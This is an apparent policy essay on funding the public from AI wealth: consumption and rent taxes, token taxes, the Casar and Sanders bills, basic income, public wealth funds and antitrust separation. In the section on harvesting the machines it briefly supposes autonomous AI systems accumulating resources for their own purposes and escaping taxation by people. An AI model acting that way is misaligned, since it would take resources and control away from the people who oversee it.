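No real government could charge 900 percent. People would evade the tax, trade on the black market or do more for themselves at home, since a tax on dishwashers encourages people to wash up by hand. The damage grows roughly with the square of the tax rate. Korinek and Lockwood therefore accept a tax on the normal return to capital as a second-best tool once the consumption tax can go no higher. They also suggest different rates for different goods, such as a higher rate on digital services, which are easy to monitor. Raising more ordinary amounts of revenue looks manageable. They estimate that a US consumption tax that replaced every other tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent, compared with the 27 percent VAT that Hungary already charges.

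### Taxing rents

A tax on rent does not reduce economic efficiency. The $100 million data centre that earns $20 million a year would still be worth building if the state took most of its $12 million of rent. Korinek and Lockwood list possible sources of rent in an AI economy: land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits, datasets that nobody can replicate, and monopoly profits.

Separating rent from the normal return is harder, but in theory a cash-flow tax does it automatically. At a 50 percent rate, the owner of the data centre deducts the whole $100 million at once, which saves $50 million in tax, and then pays the state half of the $20 million earned each year. The state has in effect funded half the project in exchange for half the earnings. The owner has put in the other $50 million and earns $10 million a year on it, still a 20 percent return. An investment that earned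 only the 8 percent normal return would also remain as worthwhile as before.

A state that shares in companies' profits like a silent partner must also share their losses. If nine out of ten AI start-ups fail, the tenth must earn enough to cover the others' losses, and taxing all of that profit as rent would discourage investment in new start-ups. To avoid this, the state would have to send refunds to failed companies, which would be hard to defend politically. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge the problem, and it is one reason governments use taxes on pure rent much less than they should in theory.

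### Harvesting the machines

Consumption taxes also fail if most output never reaches a human consumer. A few owners might already have everything they want and reinvest the rest, or autonomous AI systems might accumulate resources for their own purposes. The state would then have to tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting from a growing tree, since taking more today leaves less to grow.

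In their model, people consume a fraction τ of the capital each year, and the rest grows by some factor G. After t years, consumption is proportional to τ × (1 − τ)^t × G^t. The model measures wellbeing by the logarithm of consumption, so a 1 percent gain counts equally for rich and poor generations. It also gives each year β times the weight of the year before. Adding up all the years, the best τ is the one that maximises

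ln τ / (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)².

The maximum is at τ = 1 − β, which is roughly the rate at which people discount the future. If next year counts for 96 percent as much as this year, the best tax rate is 4 percent. G doesn't affect the best rate because faster growth adds the same amount to the total at any tax rate.

The 4 percent applies to the whole stock of capital, so it works like an annual wealth tax. If capital grows 20 percent a year before tax, the state takes about a quarter of the growth. With the same discount rate and growth, Korinek and Lockwood get about 11 percent instead if people are less willing to trade consumption now for consumption later. The 4 percent is therefore only an illustration of the broader point that the rate should depend on how patient people are.

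In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), a comment on an earlier draft, Harvard Business School economist Matthew Weinzierl doubts that such a tax would mean much. He asks why AI systems that nobody controls would let people tax them at all. The model doesn't address this question because it assumes that the government can collect the tax. If humans remain in charge, Weinzierl thinks taxing capital will be easier than Korinek and Lockwood fear, since losing a little investment hardly matters amid such abundance.

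### Tokens, chips and robots

Most AI taxes in public debate fit in this framework. Token taxes apply to the small units of text or data that AI models process, compute taxes to chips and data centres, and robot taxes to owning or operating robots.

| Tax | What it resembles | Korinek and Lockwood's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | A consumption tax, if only final users pay | Use it while people are the main consumers, and exempt businesses |
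| Tax on services that robots or AI provide to consumers | A consumption tax | The same |
| Compute tax | A tax on capital | Save it mainly for an economy in which AI systems hold the wealth |
| Robot tax | A tax on capital | The same |

The exemption for businesses prevents double taxation. Suppose a bakery uses AI to plan its deliveries. A tax on its tokens would raise the price of bread, and a VAT would then tax the bread again. The token tax would also push the bakery towards worse delivery routes, which would leave less for everyone to share.

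Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax that the AI company would add to its bill as a percentage. The cloud company that runs the model would check the number of tokens from outside, rely on typical usage for that kind of model if the check failed, and inspect the model's internal workings only as a last resort. Countries without AI companies could also collect the tax, because it applies where people use the model. The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so a flat charge per token would tax speakers of some languages more heavily. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates to correct for this.

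They present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, but they exempt business use. A company that replaced its call centre with AI would therefore pay no token tax on that AI. The exemption keeps the token tax a clean consumption tax but largely prevents it from deterring automation.

Bill Gates wants a tax that deters automation. OnLabor explains that employers pay payroll tax on a worker's wages but can deduct the price of a robot or an AI service as a business expense. In the US, an employer owes $7,650 in payroll tax on a $100,000 salary and none on $100,000 spent on AI tokens. The Tax Foundation argues that the tax code doesn't favour automation, because companies can deduct pay in full but have historically had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. That is a fair point about equipment, but AI services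 are usually a running cost, which companies deduct at once, and employers still owe payroll tax on wages.

### The Casar bill

Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 6 August 2026. The bill includes a token tax. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies, whichever is higher. The 3 percent would normally be higher on ordinary sales, so the token calculation probably matters most for AI that a company gives away or uses itself.

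Those rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and they rise as unemployment does. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a policy-tracking service. U-4 adds people who have given up looking for work to the official count. When a company runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, there is no seller to tax, so the company itself would pay if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office.

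The revenue would fund jobs instead of cash payments. A new Work Protection Administration would give grants to states, cities, tribes, unions, schools and non-profits to hire people for work such as building housing and caring for children and the elderly. Each job would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance, and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

The House sent the bill to two committees and has not voted on it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Casar would have to introduce it again. His position will be stronger then. *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that he will again lead the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and will meet the incoming Speaker every week. Tax bills also have an easier route through the Senate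 than most bills, though a president can still veto them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that they can pass with a simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation.

The bill taxes the wrong thing by Korinek and Lockwood's standard, because it covers AI that businesses use in production. But Casar wants an AI tax partly to slow job losses, as he argues in The American Prospect. Korinek and Lockwood allow for a version of this argument. When redistribution is difficult, taxing machines that replace workers can steer inventors towards machines that help workers, although this stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

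At 2 or 3 percent, however, the tax would rarely stop an employer from replacing workers with AI. If AI can do a job for a tenth of a worker's pay, it will still cost about a tenth after a 3 percent surcharge. A rate high enough to prevent layoffs would also reduce the AI sales that fund the jobs programme. The automatic increase is the better part of the design, because it commits Congress to raising more money if mass unemployment occurs and costs relatively little if it doesn't.

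### What a basic income would cost

Others would pay everyone a universal basic income, a regular, equal and unconditional cash payment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved towards this idea. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, he suggested a token tax on AI companies, including his own, to offset job losses, according to the blog post *UBI* (2025). He floated a rate of perhaps 3 percent of the revenue that companies earn when people use their models. In January 2026 he called for progressive taxation, Fortune (2026) reported. By June he was proposing a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

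A basic income of $1,000 a month for each of the about 270 million adults in the United States would cost a little over $3.2 trillion a year, or about a tenth of national output. Unless the payment replaced other spending, total taxes would have to rise from roughly 25 percent of output to 35 percent. Since consumption is about two-thirds of output, a consumption tax of around 15 percent could cover the cost.

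A narrow tax on AI could not raise $3.2 trillion a year. At a rate of 3 percent of revenue, AI companies would need annual sales of more than $100 trillion, about three times the size of the US economy. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, warn that a specific AI tax would achieve far less than its supporters hope. Patel and Gordon would reform capital taxation more broadly. Token taxes and capital taxes also differ in how well they would keep up with long-run growth, which is a separate dispute.

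Recent trials suggest that such payments reduce work slightly or not at all. From 2020 to 2023, the American non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that the recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and their partners cut back by a similar amount. In a German trial, 122 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years. Researchers reported in 2025 that the recipients had kept working about 40 hours a week, about as much as those who received nothing.

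These trials provide little evidence about how a permanent payment would affect work. Someone who knows that the money will stop after three years has good reason to keep a job, and the recipients didn't pay the higher taxes that a national scheme would need. If AI eliminates most jobs, though, it matters less whether a basic income discourages work, because there would be few jobs for people to turn down.

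Weinzierl has a different worry, that money alone won't help people through the loss of their careers. He would consider subsidising work through negative tax rates, so that people could earn a living from jobs with little market value. Such jobs could include tasks that people find meaningful but nobody pays for, and new kinds of work that public investment creates. The Casar bill has a similar aim, but uses grants to employers. Korinek and Lockwood reply that the state should tie payments to work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding for themselves, such as the structure it gives to a day, or benefits for others, such as political stability. Otherwise people are better off with the same money and the freedom to choose whether to work. The disagreement depends on how well people would live without jobs, which short trials in economies full of jobs can't settle.

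### Who bears the tax

Poor people spend nearly all their income and rich people save much of theirs, so a consumption tax takes a larger share of a poor person's income. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, a critic named Bray calls AI excise taxes "regressive" because companies would pass them on to consumers. Bray would rather extend existing VATs to digital services they don't yet cover.

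The objection is much weaker if the government returns the revenue as equal payments. With a 15 percent tax and a $12,000 basic income, someone who spends $30,000 a year pays $4,500 in tax and comes out $7,500 ahead. Someone who spends $80,000 breaks even, and someone who spends $1 million pays $150,000 and loses $138,000 on net. Korinek and Lockwood add that a government could also make the tax itself progressive by taxing income minus savings at rates that rise with the amount. But a legislature that kept the tax and cut the basic income would leave the poor worse off than before.

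A consumption tax also leaves unspent wealth untaxed. Someone with $100 billion in AI shares who lives on $10 million a year pays tax only on the $10 million. They can use the rest to buy rivals, newspapers and more data centres. Korinek and Lockwood's efficiency result depends on this, because their tax avoids harming investment by not taxing accumulation. In their model, people care only about consumption and leisure, so the village counts as perfectly equal when everyone consumes the same amount, even if one person still decides what every machine makes.

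Weinzierl thinks there is still a reason to tax capital, because taxes help make the whole political and economic system legitimate, and this benefit may far outweigh the lost investment. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, despite the standard theory against taxing capital. Ramzanali notes that governments have long used taxes to check concentrated economic and political power.

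To have that effect, the rates would need to be much higher than those that raise money efficiently. Under the 4 percent harvesting tax, capital that grows 20 percent a year before tax would still grow about 15 percent after it. The owners' holdings would shrink only if the tax took more than about 17 percent of the stock each year. Even then, if recipients spent all of their payments, they would own no more of the machines than before.

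A basic income gives people some power, because they can shop elsewhere, refuse degrading work and support a strike or a campaign without depending on an employer. But the money comes from a legislature that can reduce it, and the owners keep control of production. Korinek and Lockwood themselves want governments to prepare by investing in AI companies through public funds and by spreading share ownership. They want this mainly as insurance, since shares would pay out most if AI transforms the economy and revenue from wage taxes collapses, without anyone having to pass a new tax.

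## The case for giving the public a share of ownership

Taxes give the public a share of what the owners of AI earn, for as long as legislatures keep those taxes in place. Some economists and philosophers would rather make the public an owner, so that part of the income belongs to everyone from the start. They argue that governments find it harder to take back property than to cut benefits, and that owners can have a say in what companies do.

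### Property-owning democracy

Noel Skelton, a Scottish Conservative politician, coined the phrase "property-owning democracy" in 1923 to describe an alternative to socialism. The British economist James Meade developed the idea into a theory in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), partly because he worried about automation. He imagined machines doing so much of the work that output rose while wages fell. A few people would then own nearly everything, and many of the rest would become their servants.

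Meade doubted the usual remedies. Unions and minimum wages could hold pay up, but employers would hire fewer people. A welfare state could support everyone else by taxing the rich, but high tax rates would weaken incentives, and property would stay concentrated. If everyone owned a similar amount of property, people who lost wages could make up the loss with income from what they owned. Meade also valued the security of owning property, since someone with savings can turn down a bad job. He wanted to tax heirs according to how much they had already received, which would give rich parents a reason to leave money to people with little.

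In a later plan, *Agathotopia* (1989), Meade wanted the state to acquire about half the nation's business assets and pay the income to everyone, while private managers kept running the companies. He called this "topsy-turvy nationalisation", because ordinary nationalisation had given governments control of companies but little income from them.

The American philosopher John Rawls borrowed the phrase "property-owning democracy" from Meade. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he rejected even a generous welfare state because it lets a small class own almost all the productive assets. He expected such a class to control the economy and, through it, much of politics. Rawls therefore wanted to spread ownership of assets at the start of each period, not merely top up low incomes at the end.

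Rawls counted education and skills among those assets. If AI makes skills nearly worthless, his programme has to rely entirely on shares, land and machines. His argument about politics also requires people to vote their shares, not just collect dividends.

### Universal basic capital

Universal basic capital would give everyone an equal holding of income-earning assets, usually one they could not sell. Gardels argues in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that broader ownership of the AI economy is the key to narrowing inequality.

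The ban on selling matters because poor people often need cash right away. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply or put them into funds that collapsed, and within a few years a small group controlled many of the most valuable companies. But shares that people can't sell or borrow against give them less of the independence Meade valued, because owners can't use the shares to pay for a course or start a business.

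Britain's experience suggests that property given by the state is safer from later cuts than a benefit, though only for people who already have it. In 2005 a Labour government began opening Child Trust Fund accounts for young children, usually with £250 in each. To save money, the next government stopped opening accounts for babies born from January 2011, but children who already had accounts kept them.

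A 2025 US law offers each American child born from 2025 to 2028 a Trump account, an investment account with $1,000 in it. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes to make these accounts permanent and gradually extend them to all working-age adults, starting with young people entering work and employees in jobs that AI threatens. Holders could withdraw money to retrain or move house, and shares in AI companies could help fund the accounts.

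Anthropic concedes that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. At 7 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 invested at birth grows to about $3,400 by age eighteen. An account that pays out 5 percent a year needs $20,000 to provide $1,000 annually.

### The windfall clause

A windfall clause would share an AI company's profits but not its ownership. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, then mostly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed it in 2020. The company would make a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous relative to the world economy. Signing would cost little at first, because any one company is unlikely to earn such profits, but a company that was already earning them would have a strong reason to refuse.

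In one illustrative schedule, a company gives away nothing from profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. If the world produces $120 trillion a year, a company with $100 billion in profits owes nothing, while one with $3 trillion owes about $371 billion.

OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with the rest going to its non-profit parent. When it restructured in October 2025, it dropped the cap and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the shares. That may have been a fair exchange, but it happened just as very large profits began to look possible. A windfall clause would need someone outside the company with the power to enforce it.

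### Ideas from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (first published in April 2026) suggests a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to the passage Gardels quotes, the fund could invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open where the fund would get its first assets, and called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By June it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to receive grants.

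Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested paying for it by taxing companies above a certain size 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept every share, it would own 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after about 27.

Anthropic has been more guarded about public wealth funds than its critics and admirers suggest. Senator Bernie Sanders cites the company as having proposed national funds with stakes in AI. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists such funds, along with a British proposal for an "AI Bond", among ideas for a future with dramatic job losses, but adds that the ideas are not necessarily the company's positions. The 2026 framework recommends capital accounts now, but treats public wealth funds and part-ownership of AI companies by workers only as possibilities to study in case unemployment passes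 its historical peaks.

Altman has also floated universal basic compute, in which everyone would receive some of the computing power that runs an AI model. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quotes him as saying on a podcast, "Everybody gets like a slice of GPT-7's compute." People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research. TechSpot noted that Altman gave no further detail at the time. Weeks reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that Altman has more recently said he believes less in basic income than he did and prefers "collective ownership", whether of compute, shares or something else.

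A slice of compute could mean a fixed number of tokens or a fixed fraction of a company's capacity. If the price of tokens fell by 90 percent, a fixed number of tokens that had sold for $1,000 a year would sell for $100. A fixed fraction would hold its value better, because the holder would get more tokens as the company built more data centres. In both cases, the company would still own the machines and decide which models run on them. Quartz describes the idea as a more complicated form of basic income that gives the AI companies a cut.

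### Talks about donated shares

OpenAI's most concrete offer is to donate some of its shares. It has discussed a donation of 1 to 5 percent with White House officials for more than a year, which would start a public fund without using taxpayers' money, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Altman wants every leading American AI developer to give the same percentage to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth.

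In June 2026, President Trump became more open to giving the public a stake in AI companies, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Anthropic was "sitting it out" at the time, according to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026).

In early July the talks were still very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). One option was to put the donated shares into Trump accounts. Some investors told Axios the offer looked like a publicity stunt.

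The administration has made little progress towards a national wealth fund since Trump first raised the idea in February 2025, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). Meanwhile, the administration has made 30 investment deals worth $27 billion in companies such as Intel and U.S. Steel. Income from those stakes goes to the government and is not earmarked, and Schena knows of no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people whom AI harms. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described the AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion. No AI company had announced a donation by early December.

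### The Sanders bill

Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that these companies built their models from humanity's books, music, computer code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share the wealth. The argument supports some public claim, but it doesn't explain why the share should be half. It also fits language models better than chips and data centres, which the bill covers too. And much of the writing came from people outside the United States, who would receive nothing.

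His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centres, the hardware inside them or advanced robots. A company with other businesses would first have to split off its AI business. It would then issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the total.

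The tax takes no cash from the company. Suppose that a company is worth $1 trillion and has 100 shares, each worth $10 billion. It creates another 100 and hands them to the Treasury. The company has the same data centres, staff and bank balance as before, so it is still worth $1 trillion, but each share is now worth $5 billion. A founder with 10 shares has gone from owning 10 percent of the company to 5 percent, and from $100 billion to $50 billion. In general, a company with N shares that wants to give the state a fraction s must issue

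N × s / (1 − s)

new ones. A 5 percent stake takes only 5.26 new shares for every existing 100.

The fund would receive half of each class of shares, so a founder couldn't keep control through a special class with extra votes. A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would cast the fund's votes and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's approval, from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party.

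Sanders presents these votes as a power to block harmful decisions, but the bill contains no separate veto. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could stop anything that needs a majority of shareholders, such as most mergers. But shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model or automate a call centre, so on such questions the commission would depend on its directors, who might only be able to deadlock the board.

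Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders. They would not have to pursue high profits, so a director could lawfully support a slower rollout that saved jobs but cut the public's dividend. This goes much further than Meade's plan, in which the state took the income and left management alone. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) counts such "civic dividends" as a main benefit of public stakes, one that it says critics overlook.

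*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69 percent of Americans supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) noted that the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The Senate has not voted on it, and like the Casar bill, it will lapse in early January 2027.

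### What the shares would pay

Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that half of the companies would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5 percent payout would give everyone more than $1,000 a year. (The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) makes the payment twelve times too large.) For a population of 340 million, the same payout rate gives these results:

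| Public stake | Value of the stake | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of companies worth $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| 5 percent of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 5 percent of one company worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $7.35 |
| 5 percent of OpenAI, at its March 2026 value of $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6.26 |

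A gift from OpenAI alone would therefore give each American about the price of a sandwich each year. Even the Sanders fund would pay out little compared with wages. A critique in Prospect points out that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, and the fund's annual payout of $350 billion is about 3 percent of that. To pay every adult $1,000 a month from a 5 percent payout, the fund would need about $65 trillion, or nine times Sanders's estimate. AI companies might become that valuable if AI did most of the economy's work. Until then, the fund would only supplement other income.

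The fund might not have the cash to pay even $1,000. Payouts must not require it to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. Dividends also go to all shareholders, so for the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, half of it to private owners. If they paid dividends of 1 percent of their value, each American would get about $206.

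Congress would also have to approve the spending every year and could put the money into health care, education or housing instead of payments. Citizens would not own the shares individually. A future Congress could stop the payments as easily as it could cut a basic income, which removes much of the security that ownership is meant to provide. The fund's lasting advantage over a tax is that the public would already own the shares if their value rose sharply.

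### How the designs compare

The proposals differ most in who would control the shares, and several leave that question open.

| Design | Who holds the votes | Can the shares be sold? | Who receives the income | If AI stocks fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Not settled | Probably, since the fund would spread its investments | Citizens, perhaps as direct payments | Other investments soften the loss |
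| Donated stakes of 1 to 5 percent | Not settled | Not settled | Citizens, through a fund or individual accounts | A small payment gets smaller |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | Not settled | Yes, at least to pay for retraining, moving and similar costs | The account holder | The holder's balance falls if it includes AI shares |
| Universal basic compute | Nobody, because compute carries no votes | People can resell their compute | The person who uses or sells it | The allotment continues if the provider survives |
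| Sanders bill | A public commission | Payouts cannot force a sale | Congress chooses between payments and public services | The payment falls, and the fund cannot rescue companies |

Individual accounts come closest to what Meade and Rawls meant by property-owning democracy, because citizens own the assets themselves. But these accounts would do little to spread control if fund managers cast the shareholder votes. The Sanders bill would shift the most control, but it would give that control to seven commissioners, which raises the conflicts of interest that arise whenever a state both owns and regulates companies.

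### Would investors stop investing?

A surprise tax on existing shares can't undo investments already made. It would do little harm to future investment if everyone believed it would never happen again, but investors might reasonably doubt that. Start-up owners would also know that success would cost them half of their company. Suppose a start-up is worth $5 billion and has AI sales of $190 million a year. Another $11 million of sales would push it over the threshold and cost its owners $2.5 billion, so they would do better to stop growing or move into a business that the bill doesn't cover. A tax that rose gradually with sales would avoid this jump.

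A less obvious problem arises when a company already in the fund needs more money. Sanders calls the tax one-time, but the bill also requires a company to give the Treasury a matching share whenever it issues a new share to an investor or an employee. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre that will add exactly $10 billion to the company's value. The fund receives an equal number of shares free, which gives it half of the data centre. The new investors must still get shares worth the $10 billion they paid, so the earlier private owners lose $5 billion, and would break even only if the data centre added $20 billion.

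In general, if the state takes a fraction s of all new shares, a project that costs c and depends on selling shares must add at least

c / (1 − s)

to the company's value before private owners gain from it. At 50 percent, projects must be worth twice their cost. At 5 percent, they need to be worth only about 5 percent more than their cost, so a small stake would do little damage even with the same matching rule.

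The cash-flow tax avoids this problem because the state pays half the cost in exchange for half the earnings. Sanders could copy it by having the fund pay for its matching shares, although this would put public money at risk. As the bill stands, companies would have reason to borrow instead of selling shares, since loans trigger no extra tax. The added debt would make them more likely to fail in a downturn.

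### What happens if AI stocks fall

Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if they lost value. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value. If AI stocks halved and stayed there, the yearly payment would drop to about $515. Such swings are common in the industry. AI-linked stocks lost more than $1 trillion in the week that the proposal for donated stakes was in the news, according to Quartz.

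Citing OpenAI documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, Lichtenberg calls a government stake in companies that lose this much money "a bailout in a blazer". That description fits a government purchase of new shares for cash, but not donated shares or a stock tax, which give the company no money.

Concentrating the fund in AI can even be an advantage, because its shares would serve as the insurance that Korinek and Lockwood recommend. That insurance would fail if AI replaced workers but became a cheap commodity, which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve thought possible. The gains would then go to the businesses and consumers that use AI. A fund that also owned those businesses, as OpenAI suggests, would still pay out, but the Sanders fund could buy shares in them only by selling AI shares and giving up their voting rights.

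The Sanders bill's ban on bailouts covers only the fund's own money. Congress could still rescue an AI company with other money, and would come under pressure to do so if 340 million people were waiting for their payments. Senator Elizabeth Warren fears that public stakes would make a rescue more likely. She had already demanded assurances in November 2025 that the government would not bail out OpenAI.

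## The case for breaking up or separating the firms

Some reformers would break up the AI companies or keep them out of each other's lines of business. They want to limit economic power where it arises, so that the state has less to redistribute later. A public fund that owned half of the AI industry, by contrast, would do best if the companies stayed large and profitable.

### Brandeis on bigness

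Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who joined the US Supreme Court in 1916, gave this tradition its best-known phrase, "a curse of bigness". In *Other People's Money*, Brandeis (1913) accepted that size is not a crime but argued that it can do harm, depending on how a company gets and uses it. One of his examples was the New Haven railway, whose network shrank by 20 miles between 1899 and 1913 while its capital liabilities grew from $80 million to $426 million. More than half of the increase paid for stakes in 121 other railways, steamship lines and utilities, whose financing then passed to J. P. Morgan's bank.

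Florida later charged shops a licence fee that rose with the number of stores in a chain. The Supreme Court struck the law down, but Brandeis (1933), in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*, would have upheld it. He pointed out that 200 corporations controlled about a quarter of the nation's wealth, and that some could dominate a state. He also saw that as more people came to own shares, power passed to a few managers. The same could happen if people held equal shares in AI.

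American states once limited how large a company could grow. Until 1881, for instance, a New York business corporation could have no more than $2 million in capital. According to Brandeis, states dropped these limits mainly because companies could avoid them by incorporating in New Jersey. He thought a state should be free to tax companies for being large, whether or not large firms were more efficient, but he left voters to decide whether that was wise. Such a tax has a drawback for shoppers, since chain stores often sold goods more cheaply than corner shops.

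### Railways and banks

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to 2025, is more concerned with how companies are structured. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) focuses on companies that run a marketplace or network and also compete with the businesses that depend on it. Amazon, for example, can see which products sell best on its site and then make its own versions. Khan's remedy is structural separation, a legal rule that bars a firm in one line of business from owning another. She based it partly on two older American rules.

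The first of these rules was for railways. By 1900, six railways owned 90 percent of America's anthracite, a hard coal used to heat homes, and they left independent mines short of railway cars. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying goods they had produced or had an interest in. Lobbyists had already won exemptions for timber and oil pipelines, and in 1909 the Supreme Court narrowed the rule further. A railway could still carry coal from its own mines if it sold the coal before moving it, and it could own shares in a mining company that was truly separate.

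One railway then spun off a coal company, but the two shared offices, and the coal company's president was also the railway's vice-president. The Court rejected that arrangement in 1915, and in 1920 it ordered a railway and a coal company under one holding company to separate completely. Railways still dominated coal afterwards, partly because J. P. Morgan and other bankers controlled businesses in both industries.

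The rule for banks addresses a similar conflict of interest. A bank that owned a copper company could refuse to lend to other copper companies, or lend only to customers who bought its copper. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 barred companies that controlled two or more banks from owning most other kinds of business. By 1970 the six largest banks had each set up a holding company with only one bank, and Congress had to extend the law to cover them. Regulators began loosening the rule in the late 1990s, and Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley became major traders of oil, metals and electricity.

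ICLE, a think tank that usually favours lighter antitrust rules, argues that the reasons for separating banking from commerce have weakened. Banks now compete across state lines, and technology companies already offer payments and loans. A supporter of separation could argue that the rule should extend to technology companies because they offer these services.

Khan prefers a ban to policing bad behaviour because regulators can check whether a railway owns a mine far more easily than whether it allocates its cars fairly. A ban also stops some harmless combinations, which she accepts in exchange for a clear rule. The coal cases suggest that a ban for AI would have to cover minority stakes, shared managers and exclusive contracts as well as outright ownership.

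### Where AI companies have leverage

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application. It uses an OpenAI model, which runs in data centres such as Microsoft's, on chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan. When the paper was written, Nvidia had 80 to 95 percent of the market for the main type of AI chip, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the cloud. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, made the machines needed to produce the smallest chips.

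A company gains leverage when it controls something its competitors need. When chips are scarce, Nvidia decides which cloud companies get its chips first, and it has started offering cloud services of its own. Google rents computers to developers whose models compete with Gemini. Investment can tie chip, cloud and model businesses together even without full ownership. An FTC staff report in January 2025 described how Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, which agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

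Model developers have similar power over companies that build applications on their models. Suppose an AI legal-research service needs one answer from a model for each question it handles. The answer costs the model's developer $2 to produce, and the service's other inputs cost $3. If the developer charges outside companies $10 an answer, an independent service has costs of $13 a question. The developer can sell its own service for $12 a question and make $7, while an equally good competitor would lose $1 at that price. After separation, the developer would have no service of its own to favour, but it could still charge everyone $10 unless it faced a price cap or a rival model.

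The main tools therefore do different jobs:

| Tool | What it would change | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Companies could not buy their way into another layer if that would harm competition | Power that they already have or get through contracts |
| Structural separation | A cloud company could not own models or applications that compete with its customers' | Its ability to charge every customer a high price |
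| Interoperability duties | Customers could move data and software between suppliers more easily | Chip shortages and the suppliers' size |
| Utility-style regulation | Customers would get equal, published terms and perhaps a capped price | Private ownership and often the monopoly itself |
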